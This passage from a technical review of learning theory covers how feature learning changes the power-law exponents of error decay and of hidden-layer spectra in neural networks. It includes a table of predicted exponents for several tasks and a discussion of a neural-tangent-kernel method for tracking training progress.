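On a hard task, the squared weights that the student would need sum to infinity. Both layers therefore keep growing, and learning speeds up because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights. If the error falls as t^(−χ), the effective learning rate grows as t^(1−χ), and its sum up to step t grows as t^(2−χ). The error is still proportional to this sum to the power −r, so χ = r·(2 − χ), and therefore χ = 2r/(1 + r). On an easier task, the weights approach a finite size and the learning speed levels off. Feature learning can then lower the error by a constant factor, but it does not change the exponent.

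| Task | r | Exponent with learned features | Steps to halve the error, fixed features | Steps to halve the error, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, α = 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| MNIST-1M | 0.30 | 0.46 | 10 times | 4.5 times |
| CIFAR-5M | 0.075 | 0.14 | about 10,000 times | about 140 times |

Convolutional networks trained on MNIST-1M, an enlarged version of MNIST made with a generative model, closely followed the predicted exponent. On CIFAR-5M, networks with strong feature learning followed the prediction at first but later improved faster than predicted. In the model behind the prediction, the student can only reweight combinations of its initial features, so these networks may have learned features outside that set.

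A more controlled test used points on a circle, where the eigenfunctions are simple waves and the experimenters could set the exponent α through the activation function and the exponent τ through the target. Networks with four layers of 512 units matched the predicted exponents for r between 0.1 and 1.5, a range that includes both hard and easy tasks.

These results are compatible with those of Worschech and Rosenow, whose two-layer networks learned features but had the same exponent as the linear student late in training. Worschech and Rosenow fixed the output weights, so the two layers could not speed up each other's learning.

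Feature learning also changes the best use of compute on hard tasks. For a random teacher with α = 2, the lowest error achievable with a compute budget C falls as C^(-0.4), compared with C^(-0.33) for fixed features. The number of features sets the same loss floor in both cases, so the gain comes entirely from faster training.

### How training reshapes hidden layers

The feature spectrum of a random first layer has the same power-law exponent as the input spectrum, up to logarithmic factors. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* calculates how this exponent changes during training for a student that is a very wide two-layer linear network with as many outputs as inputs.

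The variance of the hidden layer in direction k is λ_k times the squared first-layer weight in that direction. At the start, all the weights are about the same size, so the hidden spectrum has the input exponent α. If the output layer is fixed, the variance at time t is

λ_k·[σ² + b·w*_k²·(1 − e^(-cλ_k t))²],

where σ² is the variance of the initial weights, w*_k² is the squared teacher weight, and b and c are constants. The second term is the learned part. Early in training, the expression in round brackets is close to cλ_k·t, so the learned part is proportional to λ_k³·w*_k² and has exponent 2α + τ. Once the student has learned direction k, the expression is close to 1, and the learned part is proportional to λ_k·w*_k², which is the target power. The hidden spectrum then has exponent τ.

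If both layers learn, they share the growth, and the squared first-layer weight is proportional to |w*_k| instead of w*_k². The final exponent is (α + τ)/2, halfway between the input and target exponents. For α = 2 and τ = 3, the exponent rises from 2 towards 7, then falls to 3 if only the first layer learns, or to 2.5 if both do. For a random teacher it returns to α, so a measurement at the end of training would not show the change. In the lazy regime, the exponent stays close to α throughout training.

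At any one time, strong directions may already follow the target while weaker ones still have the input exponent, so a single slope cannot describe the whole spectrum. This could produce broken power laws in trained networks and perhaps in brain recordings, although the calculation does not model the brain. In simulations with nonlinear networks, the exponent changed from α to τ over a limited range of directions when the networks learned features, and stayed near α when they did not.

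The theory applies only to networks with many outputs, because with a single output the learned part of the first layer has only one direction and no new power law can form. A related effect appears in the network that Loureiro and colleagues trained on a two-class Fashion-MNIST task. Its 2,352 hidden features initially varied in every direction, but after 200 passes through the data they varied in only 380 directions.

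Trained weights can also acquire a power-law spectrum when the inputs do not have one. In the model of Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, the inputs are isotropic, with equal variance in every direction. Training leaves a noisy copy of the teacher's strongest weights and removes the weaker ones, so the spectrum of the trained weights reflects the target's power law.

### Tracking progress along the spectrum

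In a trained network, no fixed list of eigenvalues shows how far learning has progressed. *Spectral Reach* (2026) uses the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Researchers can recompute this kernel at any point in training. The method splits the change in loss at each step into three factors:

- χ_loss, which reflects the size of the remaining error
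- χ_net, the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues
- χ_pos, which reflects where in the spectrum the remaining error lies

For a linear student on power-law inputs, the counterpart of χ_pos is the average eigenvalue of the directions that still contain error, divided by the total variance. When the error falls as t^(-r), this average eigenvalue is r/(2ηt), so it falls as 1/t for any α and τ. A tenfold drop means the remaining error lies in directions with about a tenth of the previous variance.

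In the networks that *Spectral Reach* examines, χ_pos falls by orders of magnitude during training, which by itself would slow learning almost to a halt. If the features are frozen, the kernel does not change, so χ_net stays constant and cannot compensate. If the features can change, χ_net increases, much like the effective learning rate in Bordelon and colleagues' model. The networks that learn features also learn more of the weak directions.

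*Spectral Reach* treats the low χ_pos as the main requirement for this progress and the rise in χ_net as a secondary aid. The factorisation alone cannot establish that ranking, because the factors change together. An experiment that held χ_net constant while the features continued to change would separate their effects.
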